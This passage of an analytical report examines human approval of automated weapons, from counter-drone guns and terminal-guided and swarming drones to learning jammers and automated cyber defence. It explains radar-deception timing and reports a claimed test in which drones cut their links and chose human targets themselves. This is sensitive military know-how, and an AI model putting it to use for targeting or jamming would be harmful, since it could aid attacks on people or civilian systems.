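The most obvious remedy is to reduce the number of alerts each officer handles. In the model, adding a second officer raises the chance of answering the second alert within 10 seconds from 25 to 85 per cent. The MIT experiment also gives some support for having operators focus on fewer drones at once. One overloaded participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four, missed six targets and left a drone circling for almost five minutes before he noticed.

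But software that directs an operator's attention can make performance worse. One version in the same experiment highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users did worst in the harder session because they kept trying to rearrange later attacks while current ones needed attention. Hiding less important alerts is also risky, because the software may hide an important one for the same reason that it misidentified the target.

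Grouping tracks avoids the queue, but it causes a problem if the officer can only veto the whole group. Suppose she suspects that one of eight tracks is a helicopter. If she can only cancel all eight engagements, she has to risk either the helicopter or the ship. She needs a way to remove a single track, and finding the right one uses up some of the time she has to veto.

Training could help her recognise the software's mistakes and know when they are likely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards that test whether users understand what a system can and cannot do. The nine-country experiment suggests that a short introductory course could be worse than none if it takes people from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little. However, the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone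 through a course. CSET also warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, so training cannot replace a clear display.

A more radical remedy is to return to management by consent, so that the system stops when the operator is silent. Which default is better depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let q be the share of mistakes among the engagements on which she stays silent, W the cost of a wrong shot and M the cost of missing a correct one. A system that fires on silence costs q × W per engagement on average, and a system that holds fire costs (1 − q) × M. Holding fire is better when

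W / M > (1 − q) / q

If one engagement in 50 is a mistake, the right-hand side is 49. For a warship facing a missile, M could be the loss of the ship and its crew. A wrong shot would have to be 49 times as bad as that to justify holding fire, so firing when nobody answers makes sense, even though the shot could kill a friendly pilot. For a drone looking for a supply depot, missing the target may only mean sending another drone tomorrow. Hitting a clinic by mistake is far more than 49 times as bad as that, so the drone should do nothing until someone answers.

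A supervisor who catches most mistakes lowers q, which strengthens the case for letting the system fire when she is silent. If she is tired, distracted or unable to see what the machine has missed, q rises towards the software's own error rate. A commander who relies on a veto therefore needs to know how often that particular crew catches planted errors in exercises with as many simultaneous alerts as it would face in combat.

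## Are drones and anti-drone weapons going the same way?

Small drones have given defenders on land the same problem as warship officers. A platoon or a power station may now face several attackers at once, each cheap enough to be expendable. Attack drone operators have a different problem, because their radio link often fails before the drone arrives. Both groups have turned to software, but it takes over a different part of the decision for each.

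### How long a gun crew has

Suppose a machine gun on a motorised mount guards a vehicle park. Its sensors detect a drone at 1 km, and the software needs 3 seconds to establish a track. The gun can hit targets out to 800 m, takes 2 seconds to turn and fire a burst, never misses, and must finish firing before the drone is within 100 m. The operator takes 6 seconds to approve each target, as on the warship, and can check the next target while the gun fires at the previous one. The speeds below are round figures for three kinds of drone, all arriving in a group.

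| Attacker | Speed | Time from 1 km to impact | Most the gun can hit, no approval | Most it can hit, each target approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopter | 30 m/s | 33 s | 11 | 4 |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 50 m/s | 20 s | 7 | 2 |
| Jet-powered attack drone | 150 m/s | 7 s | 1 | 0 |

A gun that requires an operator's approval can handle a single quadcopter, because she approves the shot after 9 seconds, when the drone is still 730 m away. If ten arrive together, that gun hits four, while one that fires without approval can hit all ten.

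She could keep up with the gun by spending only 2 seconds on each drone, but she would catch few mistakes. She could also approve all ten as a group. If that takes her 6 seconds, 21 seconds remain, and the gun needs 20 to shoot all ten. Against ten slow drones, then, removing the approval step has no advantage over group approval.

Jet-powered drones are too fast for either method if the crew first detects them at 1 km. But they are much larger, so radar may track them from far away. At 10 km they are 67 seconds from impact, which gives the operator time for nine approvals before the drones come within range of the gun.

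### Guns that aim themselves

Speed rules out aiming by hand. A bullet takes about a second to travel 800 m, and a jet drone crossing in front of the gun moves roughly 150 m in that time. ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, argues that even the best operator reacts too slowly to hit a small, fast target at night. That is a good reason to let a computer aim the gun, but deciding to fire is a separate job.

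In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, a robotic mount for an ordinary M240 machine gun. As its maker describes it, the Bullfrog detects, tracks and aims at a drone by itself, but an operator who is shown the target must approve before it fires, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026). The gun fires 850 rounds a minute, so the operator can hardly approve each bullet, and the approval presumably covers a burst or a target.

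Sengupta's Janes article, *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, instead describes the weapon as fully autonomous with a human "on the loop". Both descriptions could be true if the gun has two settings, like the much older Phalanx. Whether the approval step exists would then depend on the Marines' orders.

Cost seems to have mattered more than speed in the Marines' choice of the Bullfrog gun. *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (Sampson, 2026) contrasts interceptors that cost around $4 million with Iranian drones that cost around $35,000. Allen Control Systems, which makes the gun, says a Bullfrog kill can cost as little as $10. The Marines will add the gun to a system that is carried on two light vehicles and relies heavily on jamming. The gun would also let that system stop drones that can't be jammed.

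The only result against a group of drones comes from the company, which told Defense and Munitions that Bullfrog destroyed all seven drones "within range" in an Army exercise. Seven is close to the ten in the example, but the phrase leaves open how many others stayed out of range.

TechSpot also reported that the company's footage shows the gun switching from drones to targets on the ground, with no visible safeguard against selecting people as targets. The Pentagon's exemption for local defence would not cover a Bullfrog that selected people by itself.

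Ukraine appears to have dropped the approval step for some of its guns. Its Sky Sentinel turret carries a heavy machine gun and uses radar for initial detection. A camera then finds the object, and the software classifies it as a drone or a bird, tracks it, and calculates how far ahead to aim. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, the operator "simply monitors the system". An earlier UNITED24 Media article, from 2025, says the turret fires "all on its own", which would put the human on the loop at best.

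UNITED24 is the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform and paid for turrets with donations, so its news outlet has a reason to make them sound impressive. But the U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) also describes a system that engages targets autonomously, and notes its short range and poor performance in bad weather.

More than 12 of the turrets now protect Kyiv, and UNITED24 (2026) says another eight will follow in the surrounding region. *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* (Farrell, 2026) reported that the Air Force confirmed in October that the turrets had shot down jet-powered drones. The Air Force's claim doesn't include misses, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate. A week later, *Украинскую зенитную турель по цене танка Т-64 сожгли дешевым дроном* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, described a cheap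 drone flying unopposed into a Sky Sentinel on a tower near Kharkiv. The article blames the turret's software, but the video would look the same if the turret had been out of ammunition or switched off.

Around Kyiv, speed is a fair but not conclusive argument for automatic fire. The turrets stand close to what they protect and fire at drones on their final approach, as an Air Force reserve officer explains in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). That leaves only a few seconds to respond. But the radar that cues the turret has usually been tracking the drone for longer, so a controller could mark each drone as hostile in advance and authorize whichever turret it reaches to fire. The volume of attacks makes this harder. UNITED24 Media reports that Russia launched 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026. That is about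 230 a day, and they tend to come in waves.

Mistakes by a turret defending Kyiv also do less harm than mistakes by a Patriot battery, because the turret's bullets reach only low-flying objects nearby and few friendly aircraft fly there during a raid. At the front, more than ten units are deploying a different AI turret to protect troops from drones that are controlled through an optical fibre and so cannot be jammed, according to Army Technology. Ukraine flies many of its own drones there, so requiring human approval before the turret fires would be more useful than in Kyiv, provided the operator can tell whose drone it is.

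### Interceptor drones

Ukraine also uses drones to ram other drones. In June 2026 its defence minister announced that a new interceptor had destroyed Shaheds, the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia launches in the largest numbers. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*, software handles 95 per cent of the process. The operator picks a moving target on a display and orders the strike. The interceptor then flies to the area, recognises the Shahed and steers into it without further help.

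The remaining 5 per cent includes the approval step. A Shahed that appears on the display 20 km away, flying at 50 m/s, is almost seven minutes from the operator, so there is no need to remove her from the decision. Ukraine lacks pilots who can manually steer an interceptor towards a drone in the dark. The new system lets one person with less skill run several interceptions at once. The interceptor still has to find the target she chose, and it could mistake another nearby drone for it.

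### Finishing an attack the operator began

The most common attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The link between pilot and drone tends to fail near the target, because the enemy puts jammers there and because hills or trees can block the signal once the drone descends.

Terminal guidance covers this last stretch. While the pilot still has video, she marks a target, such as a truck. The software stores what the target looks like, finds it in each new frame, and steers the drone towards it, even if the pilot then loses the video. Litnarovych, relaying a May 2026 report, says this phase is the final several hundred metres.

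A drone flying at 30 m/s covers the last 500 m in 17 seconds. With a working link, the pilot could abort in that time if she noticed a red cross on the truck. Jamming, rather than the drone's speed, takes away that chance. A person still approves the attack by choosing this truck before the drone attacks it.

A drone whose software chooses the target works more like the Harpy. It searches an area and attacks whatever matches the types of object it has been trained to recognise. An intermediate kind of software draws boxes around possible targets and lets the pilot pick one, which is decision support.

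An update could move a drone from one group to another. If the truck disappears behind a barn after the link has failed, a drone that breaks off the attack or keeps heading for the truck's last position is still carrying out the pilot's choice. But if the drone locks on to the next truck it sees, it has chosen a target itself.

### How often either happens

Terminal guidance is now common in Ukraine. Trench Art, which covers the war, dates its large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. One Ukrainian supplier, NORDA Dynamics, has delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules. But CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so most drones have probably flown without one.

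The best figure for a single weapon is for the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone with a range of over 200 km. A defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them against targets in Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. It is unclear from the source's wording whether people or the AI picked the targets. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*, counted over 800,000 targets hit by drones of all kinds by mid-June, or about 436,000 every three months. Even if every Hornet had hit a target, Hornets would account for only about 2 per cent of that three-month figure.

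Hit rates are scarcer, and they come mostly from sources with a commercial interest. The Bumblebee, an AI-guided quadcopter from a company backed by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, reportedly scores direct hits more than 70 per cent of the time. It is unclear whether that figure counts every drone launched or only those that locked on to a target. Pilots' accounts also suggest that AI guidance helps. One told Reuters, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, that he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 km away without it.

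There is much less evidence of drones choosing their own targets. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, described a single test held about two years earlier near Chasiv Yar. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), he said ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area and switched to "Terminator mode", cutting their links, searching for targets and killing Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this.

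Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, and that officials have been discussing with companies whether to relax the ban. Small Wars Journal says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage altogether, which is very unlikely to be right because Ukrainian forces use terminal guidance so widely.

Russia's main candidate for full autonomy is a drone called the V2U. A CSIS paper says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement is more careful. CSIS gives no strike count or hit rate for either.

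### Jamming, speed or too few pilots?

Jamming is by far the strongest reason for automating attack drones, and the use of fibre-optic drones supports this. A fibre gets round jamming but leaves the pilot in control to the end, so it would not help if the problem were that pilots were too slow. StrategyPage's *Winning* reports that 32 per cent of Ukraine's drones and 24 per cent of Russia's use one. Both armies seem content to keep the pilot where they can keep the connection. A Hornet flying 200 km cannot trail a fibre, so it needs software instead.

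The second reason to make drones autonomous is a shortage of operators. According to CSIS, one FPV strike takes three to six people, including the pilot, an engineer and a commander who approves the attack. Terminal guidance makes each drone more likely to hit its target and pilots easier to train, but it does not let one pilot fly ten drones at once. One person can control that many only if the drones fly themselves, which is the purpose of a swarm.

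### What a swarm does to approval

In a swarm, drones share information and divide up the work. An operator who needs 15 seconds to check each drone can check 20 in five minutes, so checking a swarm of 100 in that time would take five operators. But a swarm is most dangerous when it strikes all at once. If all 100 strikes need approval within a minute, that takes 25 operators.

Using 25 operators to approve each attack by a 100-drone swarm would take far fewer people than current practice, where 100 FPV drones could need 300 to 600. An army could provide 25 operators, but it would have more trouble getting live video from 100 drones through jamming, and without the video the operators have nothing to check. Loss of the video link is therefore likely to make individual approval unworkable before a shortage of operators does.

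The swarms in actual use are still modest. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian forces have flown more than a hundred missions with software from the company Swarmer that lets drones decide among themselves which strikes first. If a person has already picked the targets, the drones decide only the order of the attacks, and human approval remains in place.

Approving targets as a group can preserve much of the human control over an attack. Suppose an officer looks at a recent picture of six howitzers in a field and releases eight drones against them. She has seen each gun and the ground around it. The swarm decides which drone attacks which gun and what to do with the two spares. Her approval should expire within minutes because it no longer holds if the guns move.

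An operator who approves an area has less control. She can exclude a nearby village, but she never sees what the drones attack, so the time limit matters. Suppose civilian trucks enter the area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is 8 per cent during a ten-minute mission and 99 per cent during the nine hours that a Harpy can circle.

JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* quotes the chair of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, who set out similar limits in April 2026: a defined perimeter, mission settings that the weapon cannot significantly change, and a way to deactivate it in time. A swarm beyond radio contact can meet the first two limits, but it can meet the third only if it carries a timer that ends the mission. Kokhanovskyy's drones had a defined area, but they had cut their own links, so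 they could not have received an order to stop.

### What the Pentagon changed in autumn 2026

Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's directive, which the Pentagon released on 2 October, aims to speed up the paperwork before a counter-drone weapon reaches a base, not its use in combat. The paperwork covers radio frequencies, safety reviews and permission to connect to military networks, which is to take days or weeks instead of months. The directive requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk.

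Under a corrected version dated 5 November, they are to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews also go through the task force's own lawyer.

The operator still approves each shot, but this may affect her indirectly, because safety reviewers are among the people who could discover that a gun's display doesn't give her enough information to decide whether to fire. Under the directive, a reviewer who delays the gun for that reason has to log the delay as a risk.

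Guidance from December 2025 changed the rules for bases so that commanders can act against drones before they reach the fence, according to ExecutiveGov. This may make approval easier by giving crews more time. A crew allowed to engage a 30 m/s drone at 3 km instead of 1 km gains 67 seconds, if it has a weapon that reaches that far.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an effort to buy drones faster and move spending decisions closer to front-line units. The command does not exist yet. Its planners aim for 1 October 2027 and intend to propose a commander by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new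 command of this type needs legislation, though according to the planners' memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. It does not cover who approves an attack, which is governed by Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon is rewriting separately. The command could still make individual approval harder or easier in practice. Buying drones far faster than the services train people to supervise them would leave too few supervisors to approve each target. But the same memo calls for new career fields in robotics, which could supply the trained operators a force needs to keep approving targets one at a time.

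## How does electronic warfare act before anyone can approve?

Electronic warfare is the contest over radio waves, which carry radar pulses, conversations, satellite navigation signals and drone video. Each side tries to detect and disrupt the other's signals while protecting its own. The jamming that cuts off drone pilots in Ukraine is one part of this contest. Another part, between an aircraft and the radar directing a missile towards it, runs thousands of times faster than anyone can press a button.

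### Pulses, noise and false echoes

A radar sends out a short pulse and measures how long the echo takes to return. Radio waves travel 300 m in a microsecond, so the echo from an aircraft 30 km away arrives after 200 microseconds. A radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second gets a new measurement every millisecond.

The aircraft can drown the echo in noise, but its jammer has limited power and works best when it concentrates that power on the radar's frequency. *Countermeasures*, a chapter of a naval textbook that the Federation of American Scientists put online, gives the example of a 1,000-watt jammer. It produces 100 watts per megahertz over a 10-megahertz band, but only 10 watts per megahertz over a 100-megahertz band. Some radars change frequency from one pulse to the next, so the jammer has to follow within a millisecond or spread its power over a wider band.

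Deception takes less power but more precise timing. A tracking radar follows one aircraft by ignoring every echo that does not arrive close to the expected time. The jammer first returns a copy of each pulse immediately, stronger than the real echo, and the radar's automatic circuits adjust to the copy. The jammer then delays each copy slightly more than the one before. If the delay grows by a nanosecond per pulse, the false aircraft moves away from the real one at 150 m per second. After ten seconds, the radar is tracking a point 1.5 km from the real aircraft.

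By then the jammer has responded to 10,000 pulses. If an officer took 6 seconds to approve the first copy, as on the warship, 6,000 pulses would arrive before the deception began. According to the textbook, a few seconds of confusion can be enough to let a weapon through, so a response delayed by 6 seconds may be worthless.

A person can still help the radar resist this trick. The textbook's simplest remedy is to switch the radar to manual tracking, because an operator watching the screen can see the false echo drift away from the real one. The operator is slower than the automatic circuits and tracks less smoothly, but notices the drift, which the circuits were not designed to handle.

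### What crews approve in older systems

Fighters have carried the ALQ-131 jamming pod for self-protection since the 1970s. Technicians program such pods on the ground for the threats they expect, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 1990 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, described an upgraded version whose processor was meant to apply the most effective technique against a threat. Once the pilot sets such a pod to an automatic mode, it responds to individual radars without anyone approving each response.

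Aircraft also release decoys. Flares draw away heat-seeking missiles, and chaff, a cloud of metal strips, returns false echoes. According to *ALE 47*, the maker's brochure for one dispenser, in semi-automatic mode the computer selects the type, number and timing of the decoys, and the "aircrew consents to release". In fully automatic mode, the computer also approves the release.

"Semi-automatic" can mean something different in another aircraft. According to *TM 1-1520-240-10*, a US Army manual for the Chinook helicopter, both the semi-automatic and automatic settings release decoys "without operator action" when the missile detector reports a threat. Choosing the semi-automatic setting therefore doesn't let a Chinook pilot approve the release first.

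The ALQ-99, a jamming system that specialised aircraft carry to protect other aircraft, leaves more decisions to its operators. FAS's *AN/ALQ-99* calls for operators to be able to choose, for each phase of a mission, whether the computer points the antennas, and to change individual jamming assignments by hand. An operator who assigns a jammer to a particular radar has approved the target, even though the machine handles every pulse. That is close to the Pentagon's idea of a semi-autonomous weapon.

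### A library and an experiment

Most jammers rely on a stored library of known signals, each paired with a response that specialists chose in advance, perhaps months earlier. The receiver measures a signal's frequency, pulse length and pulse rate, the software finds the closest match in the library, and the jammer starts the paired response without anyone approving it in flight.

A signal that is not in the library has no prepared response. Such signals are more common now that a radar's owners can change its signals by rewriting software. Cognitive electronic warfare uses machine learning to deal with unfamiliar signals during the mission. The system classifies the signal, tries a response, measures the effect and adjusts. People can't choose the response in advance either, because nobody has seen the signal before. They approve only the techniques the system may use and the method by which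 it chooses among them.

Haigh (2026), an engineer who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, gives two reasons in *Cognitive RF Systems* for leaving the choice to a machine: decisions have to come within milliseconds or faster, and one radio unit may have over 1,000 adjustable settings. But her account also includes planning missions and allocating equipment, which take minutes to days, so speed is no reason to take people out of that work.

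### Three techniques against an unknown radar

Suppose an aircraft has three jamming techniques. Against a certain new radar, noise would work 20 per cent of the time, the range deception described above 50 per cent, and a crowd of false targets 80 per cent. These rates are invented for illustration, and the jammer is not programmed with them. Statisticians call choosing between options with unknown success rates a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines.

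1. The receiver separates the new signal from friendly, civilian and known enemy ones.
2. The software classifies it. Rapid pulses that stay on the aircraft suggest a radar that is tracking it for a missile.
3. The jammer uses the technique with the highest estimated success rate. If two are equal, it picks the one it has tried less, and otherwise the first on its list.
4. For one second, the receiver checks whether the radar has lost track and gone back to searching.
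5. The software updates its estimate and returns to step 3.

A simple estimate is (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), which starts at 50 per cent for every technique. One possible run looks like this:

| Attempt | Technique | Does the radar lose track? | New estimate for that technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise | No | 33% |
| 2 | Range deception | Yes | 67% |
| 3 | Range deception | No | 50% |
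| 4 | False targets | Yes | 67% |
| 5 | False targets | Yes | 75% |
| 6 | False targets | No | 60% |
| 7 | False targets | Yes | 67% |
| 8 | False targets | Yes | 71% |

The jammer has found the best technique in 8 seconds, partly by luck. If the third attempt had succeeded, the estimate for range deception would have risen to 75 per cent, and the jammer might have used it for dozens of attempts without trying false targets. Engineers can prevent this by reserving, say, one attempt in ten for a technique picked at random. The drawback is that the aircraft sometimes uses a technique that looks worse while a missile crew is trying to shoot it down.

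Haigh warns that a rare radar mode may be lethal before the jammer has observed it twice. She recommends combining data with what engineers already know. For example, they might initially estimate the effectiveness of false targets at 70 per cent because the technique works on similar radars. She also suggests training a large neural network before the mission and retraining only its last layer in flight, which can be done quickly with very few examples.

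If the pilot spent 6 seconds approving each attempt, the eight attempts would take 56 seconds. In Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, Haigh says that unfamiliar transmitters can be lethal in less than a minute. The pilot also has no information about the new radar that would help her choose. Approving all three techniques before take-off takes no time in the air, and someone on the ground can spend a week considering how each might affect other people's signals.

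### What DARPA's two programmes achieved

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded two early attempts at such a system. In 2010 it invited proposals for Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), a program to counter radios that adapt to jamming. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010) lists the mobile phones that set off roadside bombs among the targets. According to DARPA's *BLADE*, the program was meant to move the work of devising countermeasures from the laboratory to the field.

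The contractor Lockheed Martin flew the software on a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft, which picked up signals from military radios, mobile phones and data links. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016) repeats the company's statement that the system identified and jammed adaptive communications. It took "minutes, not months", according to RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016). That is a large improvement on laboratory work, but a person could also approve a new countermeasure in minutes. The flights are therefore better evidence that software can devise a response in the field than that people have no time to check it.

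The sister programme, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), dealt with radars, which leave less time. DARPA wanted software to isolate an unknown radar signal, deduce the threat, create and transmit a countermeasure, and judge from the radar's behaviour whether it had worked. Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* quotes BAE Systems, the contractor, as saying that it had countered advanced threats in a "closed-loop test environment". The next phase was to test the system against the most advanced American radars. Defense One's *EW defense moves closer to reality* (2016) reports a $13.3 million contract change for that phase.

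Paul Tilghman, who managed both programmes for DARPA, expected the technology to be available within five to ten years. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, he declined to discuss schedules or test methods because the subject is sensitive. Most public claims of success therefore come from the companies that built the systems.

### What is flying in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented new American jammer still depends on people to write its responses. The Angry Kitten pod began as a training aid that imitated enemy jamming, and F-16s recently carried it in combat for the first time, in the war with Iran. It records enemy radar signals, alters them and sends them back. In *Angry Kitten Jamming Pod Testing On HC-130J Focuses On Receiving Threat Updates*, Trevithick (2026) calls a system that adapts to new signals by itself mid-mission the "holy grail" of the field, which implies that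 this pod does not yet do so.

People can now revise the jammer's instructions more quickly. Navy programmers can update it in days instead of waiting months for a contract change. During one two-week test, staff revised the pod's data file every night, according to Air Force Research Laboratory's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test*. Trevithick reports that engineers flew with the pod on an HC-130J rescue aircraft, which has far more room than a fighter, and changed the pod's techniques mid-mission. A satellite link has since cut the time needed to develop and distribute an update from several days to the gap between flights.

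So faster communication with human specialists provides some of what the DARPA programmes were meant to provide. The pod responds to each pulse automatically, but a person may have written the response that afternoon. This helps crews that fly the next day, but it will not save a crew killed within a minute of a new radar mode's first appearance.

Companies describe more independent systems. L3Harris (2026) announced that drones had detected, analysed and responded to electronic threats on a live range in July "without human intervention". The response it describes was to reroute other drones through a safe area. This involves acting automatically on a classification, which is much easier than inventing a way to jam an unfamiliar radar.

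Military Embedded Systems' *Electronic attack drone unveiled by Helsing* reports a German company's launch of an autonomous electronic warfare aircraft, but not test results. BAE says it will gradually add cognitive features to the F-15's electronic warfare system, according to FlightGlobal. Southwest Research Institute's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* claims that the institute's work goes beyond methods that only support human decisions. Electronic warfare systems have used automatic responses from a library for decades, but there is still no public evidence that a jammer has learned a new response in combat.

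### Where people still decide

People fill the library, or supply the data from which a cognitive system starts, and they choose which techniques it may use. The choice of techniques matters partly because armed forces keep some techniques and radar modes secret for a major war. A jammer free to experiment might use one of these against a minor threat, allowing the enemy to record it.

They also decide which frequencies to leave alone, which US doctrine divides into separate lists. "Taboo" frequencies, such as international distress channels, are off limits to deliberate jamming. "Protected" frequencies are ones friendly units need for a particular operation. "Guarded" frequencies are enemy ones that intelligence staff are listening to, so a commander has to weigh the value of jamming them against the loss of information. The gain from jamming can be large. According to the naval textbook,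 Egypt's jamming of Israeli radios in 1973 cut communication between aircraft and ground troops and badly weakened Israel's air support.

These lists of protected frequencies have to be ready before the mission. If an enemy radar hops to a protected frequency for one pulse, the jammer must either follow or let it go, and no officer can make that decision within a millisecond. If the rule is always to let it go, an enemy who discovers the list can avoid jamming by using those frequencies.

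Commanders also decide when to transmit. Jamming noise can hide an aircraft's distance, but it appears on the radar screen as a bright line pointing at the jammer, and some missiles home in on it. Radio transmissions can similarly expose ground forces. *Army will soon deliver first batch of detection tools* (2026) describes nine systems that show American command posts their own emissions to help them avoid becoming targets. A commander usually has minutes or hours to decide whether to keep a unit silent, but an automatic jammer that responds to a harmless radar can undo that decision instantly.

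A jammer that keeps learning during combat is harder to test. Haigh argues that testers must check how it learns, because the model they examined will not be the one in use after a few hours of combat. An officer who approves such a jammer is therefore approving a way of learning, which is much less specific than a list of responses.

### Wrong signals and false successes

Soldiers use the term "spectrum fratricide" for jamming their own side. It can happen on a single aircraft, as when the ALQ-99 jammer interferes with the radar of the Growler jet that carries it. DARPA's *Protecting Wideband RF Systems in Congested Electromagnetic Environments* (2020) warns that interference from a force's own equipment or from outside can compromise a mission. Planners can check beforehand which friendly receivers each response in a jammer's library would affect, but they can only limit the frequencies,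 power and direction of a jammer that composes its response in flight.

Civilians use frequencies close to those the military uses, and sometimes the same ones. The U.S. Army's *Army fast-tracks adaptable radars for congested environments* predicts that military radars will share spectrum with commercial communications, and describes software that learns to find clear frequencies. Everybody benefits when a radar finds a clear frequency, but a jammer looks for frequencies in use so that it can disrupt them. If it mistakes an airport radar for a military one, it will do more damage the better it has learned to jam.

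The software can also be wrong about whether its jamming worked. It has no access to the enemy's radar display, so it has to infer the effect from what the radar transmits. If a radar falls silent, the jamming may have worked, or the radar's crew may have switched to an infrared camera. If two aircraft jam the same radar and it loses track of its target, both jammers may record a success even though only one had any effect.

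An enemy who understands how the jammer learns can mislead it about what works. In the example, noise works 20 per cent of the time. Suppose the radar's crew pretend to lose track whenever they meet noise, while another sensor keeps following the aircraft. After eight apparent successes, the jammer estimates that noise works 90 per cent of the time, and it has never tried false targets. Evidence from a second source, such as whether the missile is still turning towards the aircraft, would help, but it might come too late.

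Radars can learn too. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments* (2025) describes a radar that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward and penalty, to choose its signals while a jammer switches between three techniques. Against such a radar, the success rates in the example would not stay at 20, 50 and 80 per cent, so the jammer would have to give less weight to old results and keep experimenting, which would expose more of its techniques.

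### Is this a precedent for lethal force?

Tilghman thinks electronic warfare is an excellent place to develop military AI because "we're not asking AI to control a lethal system". He says operators can correct the AI's mistakes almost immediately, while failing to respond may be very dangerous. He accepts full autonomy "within the right constrained profile". The Pentagon's exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force follows similar reasoning.

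This argument is persuasive for a jammer protecting its own aircraft. The threat determines how quickly the jammer must act, and a few seconds of noise aimed at the wrong radar usually do no lasting harm. But stopping a signal is easier than undoing its consequences. A badly aimed jammer could cause data-link and identification faults like those behind the Gettysburg shootdown, and switching it off a minute later would not restore an aircraft that had already been shot down. Interference on an ambulance channel may delay a call if it lasts ten seconds, and may lead to a death if it lasts an hour.

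The learning method is a poor precedent for lethal weapons. It works because a failed attempt does little harm and the jammer can try again a second later. The jammer in the example did well despite failing in three of its eight attempts, but a weapon that struck the wrong people that often while learning would be intolerable, however quickly it improved.

The classifier, however, could work in a weapon with little change. A Harpy already uses a stored library to select the radar it attacks. If its makers replaced that library with software that classifies unfamiliar signals, a mistake that makes a jammer disturb an airport radar for a few seconds could send an explosive drone into that radar.

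## Do cyber operations still wait for approval?

As with jamming, software defending a computer network often has to classify unfamiliar activity faster than a person could, and operators can usually reverse a wrong response. Breaking into an opponent's computers is harder to undo. Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't settle which of these actions need a person's approval. In practice, the need for approval differs among three kinds of action.

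| Action | If nobody responds | What sets the deadline | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an intrusion on one's own network | Routine blocks go ahead | The intruder | A legitimate user loses the connection |
| Repairing one's own software | Some repairs go ahead, others wait | How soon attackers exploit the flaw | Working software breaks |
| Acting on an opponent's network | Officially, nothing happens | Mostly the attacker's own plan | A third party suffers |

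### Blocking an intruder

For decades, spam filters, antivirus programs and firewalls have blocked suspicious messages, files and connections without human approval. They have done this for so long that few people think of it as autonomy. People now argue about whether stronger responses, such as disconnecting a computer from the network, should require approval.

The US Army wants to automate those too. Its August 2026 request to companies, summarised in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, calls for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to isolate computers or block traffic once suspicious behaviour meets set thresholds. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, the agents would start with seven kinds of command, from temporary firewall blocks to repairing flaws. An Army official said analysts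 still respond "at the human speed", so the Army has not yet handed this part of the work to AI. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* reports that the Army had narrowed more than 100 proposals to two by October.

The Army is worried about something like a saturation attack. Earlier in 2026, 15 technology companies helped the Pentagon rehearse a scenario in which an enemy launches thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once. If 3,000 alerts arrived together and each took two minutes to check, one analyst would need 100 hours, and a shift of 50 would need two.

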